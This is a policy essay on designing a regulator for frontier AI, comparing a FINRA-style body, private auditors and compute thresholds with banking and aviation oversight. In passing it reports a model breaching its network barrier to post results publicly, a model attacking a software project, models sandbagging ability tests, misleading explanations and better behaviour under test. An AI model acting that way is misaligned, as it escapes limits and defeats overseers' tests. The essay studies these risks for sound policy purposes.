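In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. FINRA is an industry-funded self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which the new body would oversee.

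AI developers would provide most of the proposed body's money, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. At first, developers could choose whether to submit a model for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

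*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several technology executives, including the heads of competing AI companies, praised the idea. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for such a body under the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it. The accord that the White House and six companies signed in September relies instead on auditors hired by the companies.

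In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Lawfare, 2026), Mark Thomas makes the best argument for this design, which is that an industry-funded body could pay good engineers about $1 million a year. No other proposal deals so directly with the part of the expertise gap that comes from pay. Congress could in theory let an ordinary agency pay as much, but Thomas points out that it does not write such laws. It has, however, set up self-regulatory organisations for securities, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Two hundred engineers at that salary would cost $200 million a year, or 0.2% of the revenue Todd counted.

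FINRA's record suggests that paying staff more would not solve the rest of the problem. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. The consulting firm SLCG used public information to find at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG works for law firms that sue brokers, so it has an interest in finding fault. But FINRA had the same information and more, so it seems to have been unwilling to use the power.

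Thomas's answer is to reduce the industry's control. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three, as they do at FINRA, where the split is 12 to 10. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, its government supervisor could impose one. Developers would also want the body to be strict with their rivals, but this incentive is weaker for rules that would slow all developers equally, because they would all gain from lenience.

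Thomas would also fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that it did not depend on a few developers. That would help less than it seems, since Google is both a large seller of computing power and a frontier developer. An AI body with half a dozen members also could not easily expel one, whereas FINRA oversees thousands of brokerages and can expel one without much effect on the market.

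In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, former National Security Agency and NIST officials Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) point out that tests of frontier models will soon produce national security secrets, which no FINRA examination has done. A body with early access to every developer's models would be an obvious target for spies. They also warn that if developers decide what to share, the body can judge only that material. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told reporters that a voluntary scheme needs a clear path to a compulsory one.

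Nguyen and colleagues would split the body's work. Industry could not fund decisions about what counts as safe. It could pay for shared testing equipment, but institutions with a record of serving the public would run the tests. Any company that promised money would also have to promise access to its models, including those it used only internally, and could not quietly withdraw the money or the access. Their plan protects the tests from commercial pressure better than Thomas's does, but several institutions would have to cooperate on sensitive work, and non-profits may struggle to match the salaries Thomas has in mind.

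### Does industry money weaken a regulator?

Congress funds the FAA mainly from taxes on airline tickets, cargo and fuel and from general revenue. Manufacturers' fees are not a major source of its income, though the agency did depend on Boeing for engineers and information. Writers on AI oversight nevertheless sometimes cite the FAA as a warning against industry fees. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, Moritz von Knebel writes that the agency came to depend increasingly on fees from manufacturers and that this contributed to the 737 MAX disasters. The brief gives no figure for the fees.

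The mistake matters because it leads to the wrong remedy. A government could fund an AI regulator entirely from taxes and still repeat the MCAS failure if the regulator had to rely on developers' employees for testing. Von Knebel's description fits American drug regulation better. The same brief notes that drug companies' fees pay for much of the review of new medicines, and that approvals have become faster while safety withdrawals after approval have increased. But it does not show that the fees caused either change.

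Many bank supervisors charge the banks they oversee, but Britain's inquiries blamed the lenient treatment of RBS and HBOS mainly on policy and politics. A compulsory fee gives a company little leverage, because the company cannot withhold payment or go elsewhere, as it could with an examiner it chose itself. Before the financial crisis, companies issuing securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest parallel to AI developers paying for their own evaluations.

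### Accredited private auditors

Private auditors can still be useful if a public body chooses them. Stein and colleagues point out that an auditor chosen by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again, and that the same motive gives it a reason to be thorough when a public body makes the choice. In their plan, the public body would also accredit auditors, set standards for their work and penalise bad audits.

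In the United States, private laboratories test radio devices and officials oversee the laboratories, because there are far too many devices for officials to test themselves. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement for the parts of an audit that resemble existing work, such as checking a company's computer security. Private firms can also hire faster than governments and share specialists among clients.

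In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for compulsory outside audits of the largest models, covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed, according to Coin Insider. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the proposal as an "FAA for AI". The proposal is stricter than the FAA in one respect, because it requires outside auditors, while the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees make most of the compliance findings.

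Radio devices are an imperfect precedent for AI because their tests are standard and their risks are well known. Stein and colleagues would allow companies to choose their own auditors only under those conditions, which the most important AI tests do not meet. They also warn that a private auditor might learn a great deal about frontier models and keep it from the government, and they cite Enron, the energy company whose auditors withheld information before its collapse in 2001. They therefore want the public body to see the auditors' evidence as well as their conclusions.

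Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that some third-party evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, payments that depend on the outcome and conflicts of interest. An evaluator that insists on these conditions may lose the contract to one that does not, so a regulator would probably have to make them compulsory.

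### Simple thresholds

A regulator short of experts can rely on rules that take little skill to apply. Proposals for AI usually base such rules on the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model. Thomas would apply the new body's rules to anyone with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, a level that only a handful of models on the market exceed. Officials can check that number from records of computing power without understanding what the model can do. A developer also knows before training whether the rules will apply.

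Banking offers some support for this, because the leverage ratio and the output floor limit the damage from banks' risk models that supervisors cannot fully check. These rules make a bank safer directly, since a bank with more capital can absorb a larger loss whatever caused it. A threshold for AI training only identifies which AI models deserve attention, and someone with expertise must still decide whether they are dangerous. Nobody has yet proposed a simple equivalent of bank capital for AI.

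Thomas accepts that the number of calculations measures the scale of training, not the model's abilities. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer calculations. If the number needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take a quarter as many in two years, well below the threshold. Developers could also aim just under the threshold, much as banks' trading losses exceeded their estimates less often when one more such loss would have brought a penalty.

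The remedy is to keep changing the threshold and let the regulator add particular developers by name. Thomas would give both jobs to the government supervisor, because established companies would be tempted to set the threshold in their own favor. Hassabis prefers a threshold based on scores on tests of ability. This measures the right thing, but it again requires experts to write the tests. A developer that wanted to avoid the rules might also train its model to do badly on the tests. Hassabis expects companies to want the prestige of qualifying. That is plausible while the rules are voluntary, but less so once a model can fail.

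### AI tools for regulators

Regulators could also use AI to help make up for staff shortages. Tarullo wants them to use it to search banks' confidential files for unusual patterns. A regulator overseeing AI developers would have even more to read, including records of the actions and reasoning of developers' AI agents. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, expects regulators to need such tools to keep up, and asks how officials can safely rely on a system whose expertise may exceed theirs.

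Caputo's precedent is administrative law, the rules under which legislatures and courts control expert agencies. A judge reviewing a decision about air pollution may be unable to tell whether the chemistry is right. The judge can still check whether the agency had legal authority, considered all the evidence, listened to the people affected and gave its real reasons. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI:

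- Officials would delegate a narrow task with clear instructions, such as proposing when a model's abilities call for a full safety review.
- The system would have to take account of public comments, explain its proposal and follow a set procedure.
- An accountable person would make the final decision, and some matters, such as military use of autonomous AI, would need much closer human direction.

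One danger is that the tool may have goals that differ from the regulator's, or give a convincing explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. Caputo replies that researchers can inspect an AI system's internal workings and written reasoning, which may eventually reveal more about its motives than anyone can learn about a human official's. That is a hope about future methods, and the paper is a legal argument that includes no experiments.

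Procedural checks also have limits when the person doing them lacks expertise. Boeing gave reasons for its MCAS calculations, and it took engineers to see that one of them relied on a figure meant for something else. An official who cannot judge an AI tool's reasoning may approve a mistake that comes with a plausible explanation.

An agency that used a developer's AI model to inspect that same developer would be repeating the FAA's arrangement with Boeing, and would also reveal to the company what it was looking for. It could instead use models from several competing companies, or run an open model on its own computers, and test the tools by planting known faults in the files. With those precautions, AI tools would probably help most with reading and sorting, where a person can easily check a flagged document against the tool's output. They would do little for an agency that already knew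 about a problem and was reluctant to act.

### Where AI resembles banking and aviation

In finance, aviation and AI, a few companies matter most, failures can hurt people who had no say in the risk, and specialists earn much more in industry than in government. Because there are few companies, regulators can afford dedicated teams, but they also have fewer companies to compare and would lose much of their information if one stopped cooperating.

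AI developers' incentives probably fall between those of aircraft manufacturers and banks. A developer whose model harms its own customers will lose business, as an aircraft manufacturer does after a crash. But if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who had never used it, much as a failed bank's losses fall partly on taxpayers. Downer's defence of delegation was persuasive for aircraft because manufacturers themselves want a safe product. The greater the possible harm to outsiders, the less a regulator should rely on that motive.

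The pay gap between industry and regulators is larger in AI than in banking, so the banking evidence more likely understates than overstates how hard it is for AI regulators to keep experts.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Aviation and banking have agreed-upon measures of safety, even if companies sometimes misuse them. Boeing had to show that a hazardous failure had less than a one in ten million chance of occurring, and banks estimate default rates that can later be checked against actual defaults. AI has no comparable measures. Nguyen and colleagues note that models soon score so highly on benchmarks that the tests stop being informative, and that evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are.

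Keeping the test questions secret may only partly solve the problem. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which AI companies competed for customers and money. Secret benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction in most cases but widened it in a few. The simulation was meant to suggest ideas for research and measured satisfaction, not danger, but it illustrates how companies can respond to a test in ways its designers did not intend.

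Without an agreed measure, certification is harder to copy than supervision, because an official cannot certify that a model meets an undefined standard. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's procedures and monitoring instead of a single version of a model. The door plug accident shows a risk of that approach, since Boeing had a written procedure for removing parts, but its workers had not followed it properly for at least ten years. Supervision has a weakness too. American bank examiners disagreed most about management quality, for which they had the fewest numbers.

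AI also changes faster than aircraft do. Boeing's test pilot found the danger in MCAS more than four years before the FAA certified the MAX, so the FAA had time to find it too. A 30-day review before release gives officials far less time, and the developer may change the model again soon afterwards. This faster pace is a reason not to rely on one-time approval, or on supervisors who act as slowly as Silicon Valley Bank's did.

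An airline cannot carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft, but a developer can use a model in its own business before anyone outside the company has examined it. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that received conflicting instructions about where to post its results, including one to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. OpenAI had cut the model off from the wider internet, but the model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the barrier, got through and posted the results. OpenAI paused use of the model and added safeguards.

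A review that started 30 days before release could have come too late to prevent this. Internal use is therefore a strong reason to prefer supervisors with continuous access over inspectors who wait for a finished product. Thomas would require models for internal use to pass safety tests as well, and Nguyen and colleagues would guarantee evaluators access to them. In his proposal, Hassabis mentions only reviewing models before release and fixing serious weaknesses afterwards.

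AI has no long record of accidents. Aviation regulators learned from decades of crashes which assumptions to distrust, and bank researchers could compare thousands of predicted defaults with real ones. An AI regulator that warns of a rare disaster cannot point to previous cases, so a company or a minister can dismiss the warning more easily. The lack of cases will make it just as hard to show that a costly rule is unnecessary.

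AI regulators have an advantage over bank regulators because they can put copies of a model through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar when it investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Such experiments could partly replace the history that AI regulators lack, if they have enough computing power and the model does not behave better because it recognises a test.
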